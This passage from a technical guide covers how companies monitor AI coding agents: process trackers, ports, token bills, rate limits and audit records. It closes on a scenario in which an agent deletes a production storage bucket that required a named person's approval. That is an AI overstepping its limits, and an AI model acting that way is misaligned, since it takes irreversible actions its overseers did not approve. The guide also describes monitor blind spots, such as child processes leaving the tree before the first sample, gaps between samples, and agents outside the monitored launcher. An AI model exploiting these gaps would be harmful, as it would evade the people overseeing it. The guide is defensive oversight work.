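Processor use can also give a misleading picture of whether an agent is working. On Linux, *abtop 0.4.7* divides all the processor time a process has used by the time since it started. An agent that uses 60 seconds of processor time in its first ten minutes and then stops has an average of 10% when it stops. The average takes another 90 minutes to fall below 1%, and the agent could appear to be working throughout. An agent that has been idle for eight hours could appear idle after it resumes work, because it would need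 almost five minutes of processor time to get back above 1%. Measuring use over the last few seconds avoids both errors.

Later versions of abtop have finer categories. *abtop 0.4.1* distinguishes thinking, executing, waiting, rate-limited and done, and tracks tool calls that have no result yet in the transcript. But a missing result can mean either that the command is running or that the agent is waiting for approval. Even a full trace may not separate the two afterwards. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington study of agent traces, subtracts the time a Codex command ran from the time between the model's request and the recorded output. It treats the remainder as an upper bound on waiting, since shell start-up and scheduling also take time. If Claude Code's telemetry shows a permission event for a command that has no result yet, the command is probably running.

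Other monitors show the uncertainty. *claudectl 0.15.5* has an "unknown" status for a live process with no transcript data available. A Go package called *source* (2026) labels a match "confirmed" if it is based on the process number and start time, and "guessed" if it is based on the folder and the age of a file. *agentdash* has a command that shows where every value in a row came from. A security team should prefer these features to a longer list of statuses, since it may have to decide whether to stop a session based on a single status.

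No status shows that a session is safe to ignore. A waiting agent may still hold a production credential, and a process it started earlier may still be using that credential.

### Combining the views from many machines

The design notes for *abtop 0.3.8* exclude remote monitoring from the project's aims. However, *abtop 0.4.8* can output its data as JSON, a text format that other programs can read, so a company could collect snapshots from its 320 laptops and 40 build servers. The snapshots contain redacted chat text, folder names and commands, and abtop's documentation advises against putting them in shared logs. abtop's calls to Claude to write titles also use each developer's quota, although a program that uses abtop as a library can refresh the data without them.

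To build a central list of sessions, the company first has to add the machine and user to each session record, because the record in *abtop 0.4.1* has no field for either. Process numbers are unique only on one machine at one time, so a list that used the number alone would merge process 5120 on a laptop with an unrelated process 5120 on a build server. A safer key combines a permanent machine identifier, the process number and the process's start time.

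Duplicates also arise when two feeds, such as a snapshot and the agent's telemetry, report the same session, or when somebody renames a laptop and its old entry remains. A session identifier usually resolves the first kind, but it can be out of date. When a user types `/clear` in Claude Code, the agent starts a new transcript with a new identifier but leaves the old identifier in its session file. According to the notes for *abtop 0.3.8*, abtop normally switches to the newest transcript in the folder. If two Claude Code processes share the folder, abtop can't match each transcript to its process, so it keeps the old identifiers. The central list would then show a session that doesn't match the telemetry, even though both come from the same process. Codex can also create a duplicate when it runs as an MCP server and holds session files open, so abtop omits those servers from its session list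 by default.

Clock differences can change an agent's status as well as its timestamps. Suppose the company sends each transcript's last-changed time to a central server, which applies the 30-second rule. If a laptop's clock is 40 seconds slow, a change made just now looks 40 seconds old, and a busy agent may appear to be waiting. If the clock is 40 seconds fast, the change appears to be in the future. Code that treats a future time as "just now", as abtop's does, would keep the agent in the working state for 70 seconds. The laptop should therefore send the age of the change, calculated on its own clock, and the server should record when the report arrived.

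Clock changes can also mislead a monitor that uses start times to detect when the system has given an old process number to a new program. A Microsoft test file, *OrphanedAppHostCollectorTests.cs*, covers the case in which someone changes the system clock and a live process no longer matches its recorded start time. The test requires the software to leave the application running, because the mismatch could come from either a clock change or a reused process number. The same rule is sensible for any monitor that can stop processes.

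The central list has to remove old entries, and tools differ on when. abtop hides finished sessions at once, whereas *agent-top 0.7.0* keeps a stopped session for 30 minutes. If 300 developers each start six sessions in an eight-hour day, the 30-minute rule leaves about

1,800 × 0.5/8 ≈ 113

finished sessions on the list at a typical moment. That does no harm if they are clearly marked, but a total that included them could be far too high.

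Closing a laptop's lid causes a worse error, because the laptop's last snapshot may show three working agents that have since frozen. After a few missed reports, the server should change those sessions to "unknown". It also needs a list of expected machines from the company's inventory, since a machine that has never reported will not appear in the data. The session count should be reported with the number of silent machines, as in "140 sessions on 310 machines, with 50 machines silent", because "140 sessions" alone treats the silent machines as if they had none.

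### Processes that leave the tree

A monitor can use the process tree to identify an agent's programs only while the links between parent and child processes are intact. When a parent process ends, the operating system gives its surviving children a new parent, often `init`, the first process on the machine. A program can cause this deliberately by starting an intermediate process that starts another and then exits. This removes the visible link to the agent, but it isn't evidence of hostile intent, because background services have long used the same technique.

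*MemMux* (Muku, 2026) describes a program that developers use to launch agents and track everything they start. Once a second, the program records the processes under each agent. If a previously recorded process is still alive but no longer under any agent, the program reports an escape. To shut an agent down, it signals the whole process tree while the root process is still alive, because the links between the processes disappear once the root is gone.

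Muku compared MemMux with tmux, a terminal program that keeps many sessions open, and with a baseline that launched each agent directly and stopped only its main process. The agents were scripts that allocated memory and started child processes in a fixed order. The results below are for ten agents.

| | MemMux | tmux | Launched directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes gone ten seconds after shutdown | 100% | 100% | 50% |
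| Injected escapes reported | 10 of 10 | No such feature | No such feature |

The 50% figure arose because each agent in the test had one child, so stopping only the parents left half of the processes running. An agent with five children would have left five-sixths of its processes behind. The problem also occurred with real agents. When Muku stopped three Claude Code agents in the middle of their work, the direct method left three processes holding 525 MiB of memory, while tmux and MemMux left none. MemMux's advantage over tmux is that it reports escapes; the paper acknowledges that it is no better at ordinary clean-up.

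The ten escapes mostly confirm that the mechanism works. They were near-identical processes that ran for several seconds, long enough for several samples. MemMux cannot detect a process that leaves the tree before the first sample, however long it then runs. If a child leaves a tenth of a second after it starts, MemMux will miss it about nine times in ten. It can also miss a known process that escapes and ends between two samples. An endpoint log such as Sysmon's could close the first gap by recording each process as it starts. None of the real Claude Code sessions produced an escape, so the test gives no estimate of how often agents cause them.

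Monitoring used about 0.6% of CPU with one agent, 1.5% with five and 2.7% with ten, the last of which is above Muku's 2% target. Usage rose almost linearly, by about 0.23 percentage points per agent, so twenty agents might use about 5%. CPU use also varied greatly between machines. With three real agents, it was 1.6% on a smaller Linux server and 0.012% on a Mac. A company should measure CPU use on its own build servers before enabling monitoring everywhere.

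The evidence comes from MemMux's own developer. The tests mostly used synthetic agents, and the largest, a separate test of memory limits, covered only twelve. The external checker shared MemMux's accounting code, so a mistake in that code could affect both. For a security team, the most important limit is that MemMux follows only agents started through it, so it cannot detect an unapproved agent in another terminal window. A company can use it to supervise known agents more closely but still has to find the others.

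### What a port shows

A coding agent that calls a model provider makes an outgoing connection from its own process. This doesn't require a listening port, so a search of listening ports will miss most agents. The ports it does find often belong to something an agent started, such as a web server, an MCP server or a local model.

The address a program listens on matters as much as the port number. A program listening on 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from the same machine, while one listening on 0.0.0.0 accepts them on all the machine's IPv4 addresses. The IPv6 equivalents are `::1` and `::`. For port 3000, the Linux connection table lists the first case as `0100007F:0BB8` and the second as `00000000:0BB8`. *abtop 0.4.7* keeps only the part after the colon, which is 3000 in hexadecimal, so a private test server and one open to the whole office look the same in abtop. A company that builds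 on abtop's data should add the address, which the operating system's own tools already provide.

Even the full address doesn't show who can connect. A firewall may block a port that is open on every address, and a tunnel or proxy may make a port reachable from outside even though it is open only to the same machine. Other programs on that machine, including other agents, can usually reach such a port without a tunnel. To find out whether an outsider can connect, somebody has to try from outside or examine every firewall and proxy on the way.

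To find the owner of a port on Linux, abtop matches the port's internal identifier to the files that each process has open. If abtop lacks permission to read another user's process, it leaves the port out, so a developer may not see a server running as administrator. abtop also covers only TCP ports and can record only one port per child process. When a program runs in a container, the container software may own the port on the host, and the team then has to look inside the container to identify the program that answers.

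### A web server that nobody stopped

An agent working on the `billing` project starts a web server on port 3000 to check a page. The developer ends the session, but the server keeps running. *abtop 0.4.7* lists the port as an "orphan" if it earlier detected the server under a live session and the server is still listening on the same port. If abtop started after the session ended, it has no record linking the server to the session and doesn't list the server. The word "orphan" can also mislead, because abtop applies it to a server that left the session's process tree while the session was still running.

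abtop's entry shows the project, the command and the port. It doesn't show whether anyone still needs the server. A colleague may be testing against it, and one keystroke in abtop kills every orphan on the list. Before using it, the developer should check for current connections and ask anyone who shares the machine. The security team can check the address and whether the server has real customer data behind it. If it listens only on 127.0.0.1 and uses invented data, a reminder to the developer is enough.

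The server is probably not an agent but a piece of second-order shadow IT, and it needs an owner or an end date.

### A model server on a laptop

A scan might find Ollama listening on its default port, 11434, on a developer's laptop. The process name and path are good evidence that the program is Ollama, while the port number alone would only be a hint, since any program can use 11434. Neither shows that an agent is using Ollama, which may run in the background for weeks without handling a request.

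The team should look next at connections within the laptop. If a Python process is connected to port 11434 and has a child shell running commands, the laptop probably has a home-made agent that a network log would miss. Several programs can share one model server, so the team should check each connection separately. If only a chat window connects, the server is at most unapproved AI.

If Ollama listens on 0.0.0.0, the agent may be on another machine. The laptop running Ollama would show an incoming connection from a colleague's address, and the agent's commands would run on the colleague's laptop. Stopping Ollama would cut off the model but leave the agent in place, and its user could point it at another provider within a minute.

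### A control port open to the internet

Some agents accept instructions over a network, so that a developer can direct them from a phone or another program. If she runs such an agent on a rented cloud server and opens its control port to every address, a stranger who finds the port can give the agent instructions unless it requires a password or key. The agent will carry them out with her credentials. Checking for the listening port is a better way to detect this risk than checking the agent's outgoing calls, which look normal.

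The team should first confirm which process owns the port and which address it listens on, then test the port from a machine outside the company, with the server owner's permission. A refused connection suggests a firewall is working, at least for that route. If the connection succeeds, a harmless request without credentials will show whether the agent requires them. Requiring a password is much better than leaving access open, but anyone could still try to exploit flaws in the login page.

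If the agent does answer strangers, the company should close the port, replace every credential the agent could reach, and examine its sessions since the day the port opened. A live view helps little with that last step because it shows only which network addresses are connected now, while the firewall's logs may show who connected last week. The developer can still connect remotely through an encrypted tunnel, with the agent listening only on 127.0.0.1.

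Researchers who count such services across the internet scan public addresses for the product's usual port. Any program might answer there, so careful researchers then send a product-specific request, such as one for the version number, and count only matching replies. The total is a count of addresses, so a home server whose address changes weekly can add four or five to it in a month. Decoys set up to attract attackers add more. Scans also miss services on unusual ports and everything inside company networks. Unless the researchers test for a login, they can't tell how many of the services accept commands from anyone. A company learns more by scanning its own addresses and cloud accounts, where it can trace each result to an owner.

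### What each entry is worth

The table assumes that the monitor read the machine correctly and that nobody had tampered with it.

| Entry | What it establishes | What it suggests | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | A supported agent was running in this folder at the time of the scan | The agent was working or waiting, and the machine's usual user started it | Why she started it, whether policy allowed it, what data it sent to the model, whether the work succeeded |
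| Process | A program with this command was running under this parent and user account | The agent started it for its current task | Its purpose, whether anyone approved it, which files it read, what it changed |
| Port | This process was accepting connections at this address and number | The kind of service, and who might be able to reach it | Why it is open, whether anyone permitted it, what data passed through it, what callers achieved |

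## Reading token use and rate limits

The provider's token counts cover every machine that uses the company's account, including forgotten ones, whereas a live view covers only the machines that the company can read. The counts show how much text passed between an agent and its model, but not what the text contained or what the agent did.

### How providers count tokens

Input tokens are everything an agent sends the model, such as instructions, files and command output. Output tokens are what the model writes. Because each call resends the whole conversation, providers keep recent input in a cache to avoid processing it again. Output usually costs the most per token, new input costs less, and input read from the cache costs the least (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*).

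Suppose an agent repairs a failing test in 40 calls. The first call sends 20,000 tokens, each later call adds 2,000 to the conversation, and the model writes 500 tokens per reply. If the cache works perfectly, the session's count is:

| Type of token | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Input read from the cache | 2,262,000 |
| Input written to the cache | 98,000 |
| Output | 20,000 |
| Total | 2,380,000 |

Cache reads make up 95% of the total, although they only repeat text that was already sent. Real sessions show the same imbalance. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) studied 404 engineers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, and found that the median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received.

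The field name `input_tokens` can be misleading. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, it covers only the text after the last point that the program marked for caching, so a 50-token question about a cached 200,000-token document appears as 50 input tokens. A dashboard that added only `input_tokens` and output tokens might report about 20,000 tokens for the session above, less than 1% of the true total.

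Tokens aren't proportional to money either. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) found that output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost for an agent using the model Kimi K3. Bai and colleagues found that cache reads were the largest cost in every phase of work with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Smékal notes that the split depends on the price list and on how often the cache works, so a company can't rely on either result to convert its own bill into tokens.

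### Why the totals disagree

For the same work, a company may get different totals from the transcript, the telemetry, the gateway and the bill.

| Record | Why its total may be too high | Why its total may be too low |
|---|---|---|
| Local transcript | A program adds up repeated entries for one reply | Someone has deleted the file, or it has expired |
| Agent telemetry | A resumed session includes its earlier use | A field leaves out subagents, or the exporter has failed |
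| Gateway log | It includes retries that the provider did not bill | Calls went round the gateway, or broke off before the count arrived |
| Provider's bill | It covers another organisation in the same group | The company bought some of its use through a reseller |

The easiest mistake to make with Claude Code is counting repeated entries. One reply can produce several messages with the same identifier and the same usage figure, and Anthropic says to count that figure once. Its example has four such messages, so adding their figures would count the reply's usage four times. obol_core, an open-source program that reads Claude Code transcripts, keeps only the last entry for each identifier.

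An agent's own totals should also be read carefully. In Anthropic's software kit, the cost total is an estimate, and for a call that resumes a session, it includes the session's earlier cost. Anthropic also warns that the `usage` field undercounts once an agent starts subagents, and recommends `modelUsage` to cover the agent and all its subagents.

Two displays of token use on one laptop can disagree because one leaves out background calls. copilot-session-usage's *How Cost Estimation Works* describes a session in which the editor's panel omitted one such call, which wrote a title and used 441 input tokens and 1,245 output tokens. That difference is trivial for one session, but it would recur in every session with such a call.

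Failed calls make the gateway's token counts differ from the provider's bill. According to tianpan.co's *Token Accounting Drift* (2026), an engineer's blog post, a request that times out before it reaches the provider costs nothing, while one that fails during processing often appears on the bill. The calling program may log both the same way. When a model streams its reply, the token count arrives last, so a program that disconnects early may never receive it.

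On the provider's side, most differences come from comparing records that don't cover the same usage or costs. OpenAI advises customers whose invoice doesn't match their cost export to check that both cover the same organisation and the same UTC dates, and to include costs recorded under the organisation rather than a project. Its usage dashboard does not combine data from separate organisations. A company that uses Claude through Anthropic's platform on Amazon's cloud gets its bill through AWS Marketplace.

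### What providers limit

When traffic exceeds a rate limit, the provider refuses calls, usually with the error code 429. The table compares Anthropic's limits with those in OpenAI's *Rate limits*. Both sets of limits apply to the API, which programs use to call a model. Customers can divide their organisation into workspaces at Anthropic and projects at OpenAI.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
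| What is limited | Requests, uncached input tokens and output tokens | Requests and tokens, and for some models images or audio |
| Period | One minute | One minute or one day |
| Monthly cap | Spending, except on the Custom tier | Usage |
| Who shares the limit | The organisation, with lower limits for workspaces if it wants them | The organisation and the project |
| Models | A separate limit for each class of model | Separate limits, though some models share one |

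Neither provider sets these API limits for individuals, and OpenAI states that its limits are "not user level". Subscriptions, however, typically include a fixed allotment of tokens, according to The Week's *Tokenmaxxing*. A local display such as abtop can show how much of an account's quota is left.

Rate limits and bills count tokens differently. Anthropic excludes cache reads from its input limit, so the session above uses only 98,000 tokens of that limit, though the bill covers all 2,380,000. OpenAI counts the maximum reply length a program requests, so a program that sets the maximum higher than it needs can reach a limit early. Anthropic counts only the output the model writes.

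Ordinary work may use far less than the organisation's limit. Suppose the invented company uses 5.0 billion tokens a month with Claude Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's Scale tier. Over 22 eight-hour days, that is about 470,000 tokens a minute. If its sessions resemble the example, only about 20,000 of those are uncached input, and the limit is 10 million. A rate-limit error at that level would be surprising and worth investigating at once. It would be much less surprising if the company had set a low limit for one workspace.

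Short bursts can also cause errors. Anthropic refills the allowance continuously instead of resetting it each minute, and says it might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second.

### What a limit error reveals

A limit error shows that calls arrived faster than the account allowed. The surrounding calls help to explain why.

| What the calls look like | Likely cause | What to check |
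|---|---|---|
| Many sessions get occasional errors at busy times and succeed after waiting | Pressure on a shared allowance | Which keys used most of it |
| One key sends the same request repeatedly and gets almost no output | A retry loop | The program's retry settings |
| Many sessions start within seconds of one another | More parallel work than expected | Schedules, and agents that start other agents |

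OpenAI counts failed requests towards the limit per minute, so a program that immediately resends them can keep itself over the limit, and other programs in the project may fail too. Retries also multiply when both the application and the provider's software library make them. If the application tries each request six times and the library makes three attempts each time, one action can produce 18 requests.

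Agents that start at the same time can trigger rate-limit errors even when their total use is within the limit for a minute. Suppose the company limits a workspace to one million uncached input tokens a minute, and 40 build servers all start an agent at 2 a.m. Their first calls contain 20,000 tokens each, or 800,000 in total, which is under the limit. But if the provider enforces the limit second by second, it allows only about 17,000 tokens in the first second. Starting the agents at different times would prevent the errors.

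Providers can reject requests for reasons other than the normal rate limits. OpenAI returns an error called `slow_down` when traffic grows too quickly, even if it is within those limits, and Anthropic has similar limits on acceleration. The cause could be a new batch of agents or a thief using a stolen key. Anthropic also returns code 429 when an organisation reaches its monthly spending cap, after which API use stops until the first of the next month. On a monitoring dashboard, the whole fleet would appear inactive. The team should therefore log the full error. Preferably, it should also log the remaining allowance, which both providers can report in their response headers, because this may show that the fleet is approaching a limit before any call fails.

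### Why a limit doesn't identify a machine or a breach

The program that receives the error may have used little of the allowance. Suppose a workspace is limited to a million tokens per minute, and an approved migration job on a build server uses 970,000 of them. A developer's agent then sends a 40,000-token request in the same minute, and the provider refuses it. Her laptop records the error, although her request was only about 4% of that minute's demand and neither she nor the migration job broke a rule.

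The error message gives little help. An example in a post on OpenAI's user forum, *Multiple Apps with Separate API Keys Under One OpenAI Account*, includes the model, project and organisation, but no machine or person. Anthropic returns the workspace's identifier with each response. If every build server uses the same key, the team needs the gateway's log or the servers' own logs to tell the servers apart.

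A serious breach may stay well below any rate limit. An agent that sends a customer list to a model in one 30,000-token call uses 3% of the workspace's allowance for that minute.

### A monthly reconciliation

At the end of the month, the invented company's provider bills it for 5.0 billion tokens. The security team compares that figure with the total from its session records.

Before doing so, it has to put both figures on the same basis by using UTC dates, including cache reads on both sides, counting each reply once and checking that the bill covers only this organisation. The company uses about 0.23 billion tokens per working day, so a period that is wrong by one day could create a large false gap. If the session records left out cache reads, they might account for only 5% of the bill. The team should also collect its records during the month, because Claude Code deletes transcripts after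 30 days by default and the earliest ones would be gone before a late reconciliation.

The session records account for 4.2 billion of the 5 billion tokens billed, which leaves a gap of 0.8 billion, or 16%. The team traces 0.4 billion of the gap to build servers that send no telemetry, which it can identify by a key that only those servers hold. Another 0.1 billion comes from counting differences, mainly subagents missing from one field and failed calls that the provider billed.

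That leaves 0.3 billion, or 6% of the bill. The provider's usage data shows which keys and projects used it:

| Tokens | Share of bill | Key and project | What the team finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 billion | 3.2% | A key in the analytics project | A home-made agent on a rented cloud server |
| 0.09 billion | 1.8% | Four developers' keys in the billing project | Laptops whose telemetry had stopped |
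| 0.05 billion | 1.0% | A key created for a former contractor | No known user |

The team should replace the contractor's key immediately, since whoever holds it has no known reason to use it. For the other two findings, the team should get an owner's explanation before acting. Finding the source of the tokens doesn't make the sessions governed. The build servers' sessions still fail the question about records unless another log covers them.

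This is strong evidence that the company's accounts paid for use that its session records missed. The provider counted the tokens on its own servers, where neither a developer nor an agent could change the number. (The provider has an interest in a high count, but the company can compare a sample of calls with the counts returned in the replies.)

The evidence is weaker on who made the calls, because a key may not belong to an agent. Token volume helps a little. Bai and colleagues found that agentic coding tasks used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. If a key's calls follow one another within seconds and the input keeps growing, an agent is the most likely explanation.

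The gap also doesn't show how many agents are missing from the records. In *Tech workers go all-in on AI, but returns may be flattening*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI startup Mechanize, estimates that one agent running continuously uses 700 million tokens a week. At that rate, one agent would use 0.3 billion tokens in three days. About 126 sessions like the test repair above would use the same amount.

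The comparison provides no evidence about the use of personal accounts, other providers or local models, because none of their tokens appear on this bill. The gap could be zero no matter how much of that use there is. It could also shrink while the company loses visibility. If the team disables the analytics key and the home-made agent's author switches to her own account, next month's gap will be smaller, but the company will see less of the activity.

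Errors in the session records can hide real gaps too. If a faulty program had counted 0.2 billion tokens twice, the records would account for only 4.0 billion, and the true gap would be 1.0 billion. The team is more likely to notice this if it compares each key's use day by day. A key with more tokens in the session records than on the bill is a clear sign of double counting.

### How much token use varies

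A company may want an alarm for sessions that use far more tokens than usual. Whether that works depends on how much normal sessions vary.

Bai and colleagues ran agents with eight models on 500 programming tasks, four times each. In extreme cases, a run used up to 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task. On average, the longest of the four runs, measured in tokens, used about twice as many as the shortest. The runs that used more tokens viewed and edited the same files more often, and they were not reliably more successful.

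In an experiment with 2,700 runs, Smékal repeated identical tasks 15 times each. Token use typically varied by a factor of 1.34, meaning about two-thirds of runs used between 75% and 134% of the usual amount. With that spread, the run using the most tokens out of four would typically use about 1.8 times as many as the run using the fewest, so the two studies agree better than their headline figures suggest.

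If the company knew the usual token use for a task, it could set an alarm at twice that amount. About 1% of normal runs would set it off, assuming the logarithm of token use follows a bell curve. But Smékal used only five tasks and one model, and in practice developers also change the model's settings and their prompts. Raising the model's thinking effort from low to maximum made runs 4.8 times as expensive on average. Replacing a full specification with a short description added 30% to the cost, and on one task it more than doubled it.

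The company rarely knows how many tokens a task usually takes, since developers seldom repeat a task. Guessing from the task's difficulty doesn't work well. Bai and colleagues used tasks for which experts had estimated how long a person would need. About 7% of the tasks estimated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task estimated at over an hour.

Alarms on weekly totals have the same problem. At JetBrains, one engineer-week in ten used at least 5.3 times the median, so an alarm at five times the median would flag more than 10% of weeks with no evidence that anything was wrong. Comparing developers with their own past use works better, because Agarwal and colleagues found that the heaviest users stayed largely the same over five weeks. But that baseline changes when a new model comes out. In weeks when engineers worked with a newly released model, they used about 45% more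 tokens for the same number of commits.

A spike in token use is a good reason to check for waste, such as an agent rereading the same file for an hour. For security, though, a change in where tokens are used is more informative than a change in how many are used. For example, any use of a retired project's key deserves attention, even if it involves few tokens.

### Two sessions with the same count

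Suppose two sessions on the approved agent each use 2,380,000 tokens, with the same split between cache reads, cache writes and output. In the first, the agent repairs a failing test. In the second, a manager asks it to find patterns in a salary spreadsheet that company policy forbids anyone to send to a model. The team can't tell from token counts which session broke the policy. It needs to find out which files the agent read in each session, from the detailed telemetry, the transcript or the file server's log.

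### What happens when staff compete on tokens

Companies pay for models by the token, and some have also used token counts to judge their staff. According to the New York Times article, employees at Meta and OpenAI competed on internal leaderboards, and managers at Meta and Shopify had started to consider AI use in performance reviews. An employee created Meta's leaderboard. The Week reports that it awarded titles such as "Cache Wizard" and has since been taken down.

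The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* relays a Financial Times report that some Amazon employees used an internal agent tool, MeshClaw, to automate unnecessary tasks and raise their token counts. Amazon had set a target for more than 80% of developers to use AI each week. Token counts officially did not affect performance reviews, but one employee said managers looked at them.

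By the summer, the incentives had begun to reverse. Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use and that Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard. In July, ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) described costs rising without a similar rise in productivity.

The press reports are good evidence that some people inflated their token use, but they don't show how many did or by how much. Agarwal and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal. Their data suggests that tokens are a poor measure of output even when nobody has a reason to inflate them. JetBrains set no spending target, yet among engineer-weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th. In weeks when engineers used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Some of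 the extra tokens may have gone to useful work that never becomes a commit, such as research and planning. JetBrains sells AI coding tools and employs some of the study's authors, but a weak link between token use and output does little to help sell those tools.

Inflated use raises the baseline, which makes a real problem harder to notice. The unnecessary sessions may also pass every check, because they run on an approved tool under the company's account and break no rule. A cap can make recorded use look too low by giving heavy users a reason to continue on personal accounts. The security team should therefore record when the company introduces or removes a ranking, target or cap, and start a new baseline from that date.

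## Judging compliance with policy from the records

Token counts could not distinguish the session that repaired a test from the one that sent a forbidden salary spreadsheet to a model. Other records likewise fail to show whether other rules were followed, and security teams often discover this during an investigation, when it is too late to collect better ones. The invented company can find these gaps in advance by going through its policy one rule at a time. For each rule, the team writes a question about events, names the record needed to answer it, and tests whether that record is good enough.

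### From a rule to a question

Suppose the policy says that agents may not use production credentials, meaning the passwords and keys that open systems serving real customers. "Use" could mean that the credential was on the same laptop as the agent, that the agent read the file containing it, or that the agent signed in to a production system with it. Each of these events would appear in a different log, so the policy's author has to choose one meaning.

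A ban on sending customer data outside the company also requires deciding whether the provider of an agent's model counts as "outside". When a coding agent prints a customer file, the contents normally go to its model. If the provider counts, an agent with a remote model breaks the rule whenever it prints such a file. If not, the rule covers only other destinations, such as email or a public website.

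Once the question is clear, the team checks whether a session that followed the rule and one that broke it could have left the same record. If so, the team cannot tell from the record whether the session complied.

Many records can prove that a session broke a policy but not that it complied. For example, if the gateway's log contains a call answered by an unapproved model, the session broke the rule on approved models. If the log has no such entry, the session may have complied, or it may have bypassed the gateway.

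### The theory behind the test

Engineers worked on the same problem in the early 1990s. *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) describes how Ford wanted to detect faults in exhaust systems and Johnson Controls in heating and ventilation equipment. Faulty parts were hard to reach and there were few sensors, so engineers had to infer a stuck valve, for example, from the flow in a heating coil and the pressure at a pump.

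In 1995 Sampath and four colleagues formally defined the problem. They called a fault diagnosable if the sensor readings always reveal it with certainty within a bounded number of events after it occurs. This fails when a faulty run and a fault-free run can produce the same readings indefinitely.

Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, states the condition for a given delay. Let obs(*w*, *n*) be what a monitor has recorded after *n* steps of a run *w*. The monitor cannot guarantee detection within *D* steps exactly when two possible runs *w* and *w′* and a step *k* exist such that:

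- the fault occurs in *w* at step *k*;
- *w′* has no fault up to step *k* + *D*;
- obs(*w*, *k* + *D*) = obs(*w′*, *k* + *D*).

How quickly a team can detect a call to an unapproved model depends on how the call is made. A call through the gateway appears in its log almost at once. If the call goes directly to the provider on a company key, the team may find it only when it next reads the provider's usage data. A call on a developer's personal account may never appear in any record the company holds. Bollig also gives an example in which every fault is eventually detected, but there is no limit on how long that takes. A leaked customer list might be a similar case, discovered only when somebody publishes it.

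Runtime verification, the subject of Bollig's notes, means using the events a running system produces to check whether it follows a rule. The monitor's verdict is true, false or undecided, and "undecided" corresponds to "undetermined" in the company's reports. For a rule that forbids something, the monitor can find a breach at any point, but it usually cannot confirm compliance before the session ends, because the agent could still break the rule. A live dashboard should therefore display "no breach found so far" instead of "compliant".

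Diagnosability theory assumes a model of everything the system could do, and no company has one for its agents. A team can therefore show that a record is inadequate by finding a compliant and a non-compliant session that both produce it, but failing to think of such a pair doesn't prove that none exists. A good way to look for one is to ask a developer to build it, much as Canale and Soulis built their behavioural twins.

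### Six rules and six kinds of record

The table applies the test to six common rules. It assumes that the records are genuine and counts the provider's usage and billing data under tokens. "Breach" means that the record can prove a breach but not compliance, "both" that it can prove either, "hint" that it gives a reason to look further, and "no" that it doesn't really help.

| Rule | Live sessions | Ports | Tokens | Rate limits | Agent telemetry | Effect records |
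|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved models only | Hint | Hint | Breach | Hint | Hint | No |
| Approved MCP servers only | Breach | Hint | No | No | Hint | No |
| No production credentials | Hint | No | No | No | Hint | Breach, if agents have their own identities |
| No customer data sent outside | No | No | No | No | Breach, if it includes content | Hint |
| Human approval before deployment | No | No | No | No | Hint | Both, if they name the approver and the version |
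| Spending cap | Hint | No | Both, for the company's accounts | Hint | Hint | No |

Data on ports and rate limits cannot show whether an agent followed any of the six rules. It is easy to collect, though, and helps operators find agents and faults.

**Approved models.** Telemetry names a model for each call, but this may be only the model the agent requested. In the trace described earlier, Claude Code recorded one model while the gateway had sent the call to another. A call recorded under an approved model may therefore have run on an unapproved one, or the reverse. Hong makes the same distinction for AZOWL, where configuration records show the requested settings and evidence from the call itself has to show which model ran. The provider's usage data is better evidence. If it lists tokens for an unapproved model under a company key, somebody used that model, though the key may not identify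 the session.

**Approved MCP servers.** A process list can be better evidence than telemetry of whether agents use only approved MCP servers. Whoever adds a server to a configuration file chooses its name, so an unapproved server can have the same name as an approved one. The process list shows the command that started the server, which often includes its package. If that package is not on the approved list and the process is running under an agent, the agent has started an unapproved server. The process list doesn't show servers on other machines, so it cannot prove compliance.

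If a policy lets a developer sign in to production but not her agent, and the agent uses her credentials, the production system's log doesn't show which of them signed in. More detailed logging on that system won't help. Giving the agent a separate identity will, but the log still can't prove compliance unless something prevents the agent from using the developer's credentials.

**Customer data.** Suppose policy treats the model's provider as an outside party, and the file server logs that an agent opened `customers.csv`. The agent may have counted the lines, which would send the model only a number, or printed the file, which would send the model its full contents. The file server's log is the same in both cases. Telemetry that includes command output would distinguish them, but a reviewer would still have to check whether the names belonged to real customers or were invented test data.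 That telemetry would also miss a script that sent the file elsewhere without printing it.

Many companies leave content out of their telemetry to protect their staff. The theory calls this opacity. A system is opaque if an observer can never be sure that a secret event happened. Lafortune and colleagues describe opacity as a strong form of non-diagnosability that researchers use to express privacy requirements. A company that wants both privacy and this rule has to compromise on one of them. It could record content only for sessions on machines that can reach customer data.

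Alternatively, the company could change the rule to forbid agents from opening any file in the customer store. The file server's log can show violations if agents have their own identities. The new rule is stricter, since it also bans harmless line counts, but the team can enforce it. Muku similarly limits MemMux's guarantee to reporting the escaped processes that its sampling can catch.

**Human approval.** An "accepted" decision in the agent's telemetry may show only that a developer approved a command such as `deploy.sh`. It doesn't show which version of the software she had looked at. A deployment system that records the approver and the exact version can show whether the approval rule was followed, provided that every deployment goes through it.

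The provider's bill can prove compliance with a spending cap because it includes all spending on the account, even spending that nobody was monitoring. A cap on use at any one moment, such as memory or the number of agents running at once, is harder to check. In one of Muku's tests, MemMux had to keep its agents within 7,500 MiB of memory, and the highest sample was 7,479 MiB. Muku acknowledges that a short peak above the limit could have gone unrecorded because the samples were one second apart.

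### A deletion that the credential permitted

The company now issues each session its own short-lived credential. An agent's telemetry records that a shell command succeeded. The cloud log shows that somebody deleted a storage bucket at 10:15:32, and the identity log shows that the credential belonged to that agent's session and had permission to delete buckets. Company policy lets an agent delete production storage only after a named person has approved deleting that particular bucket.

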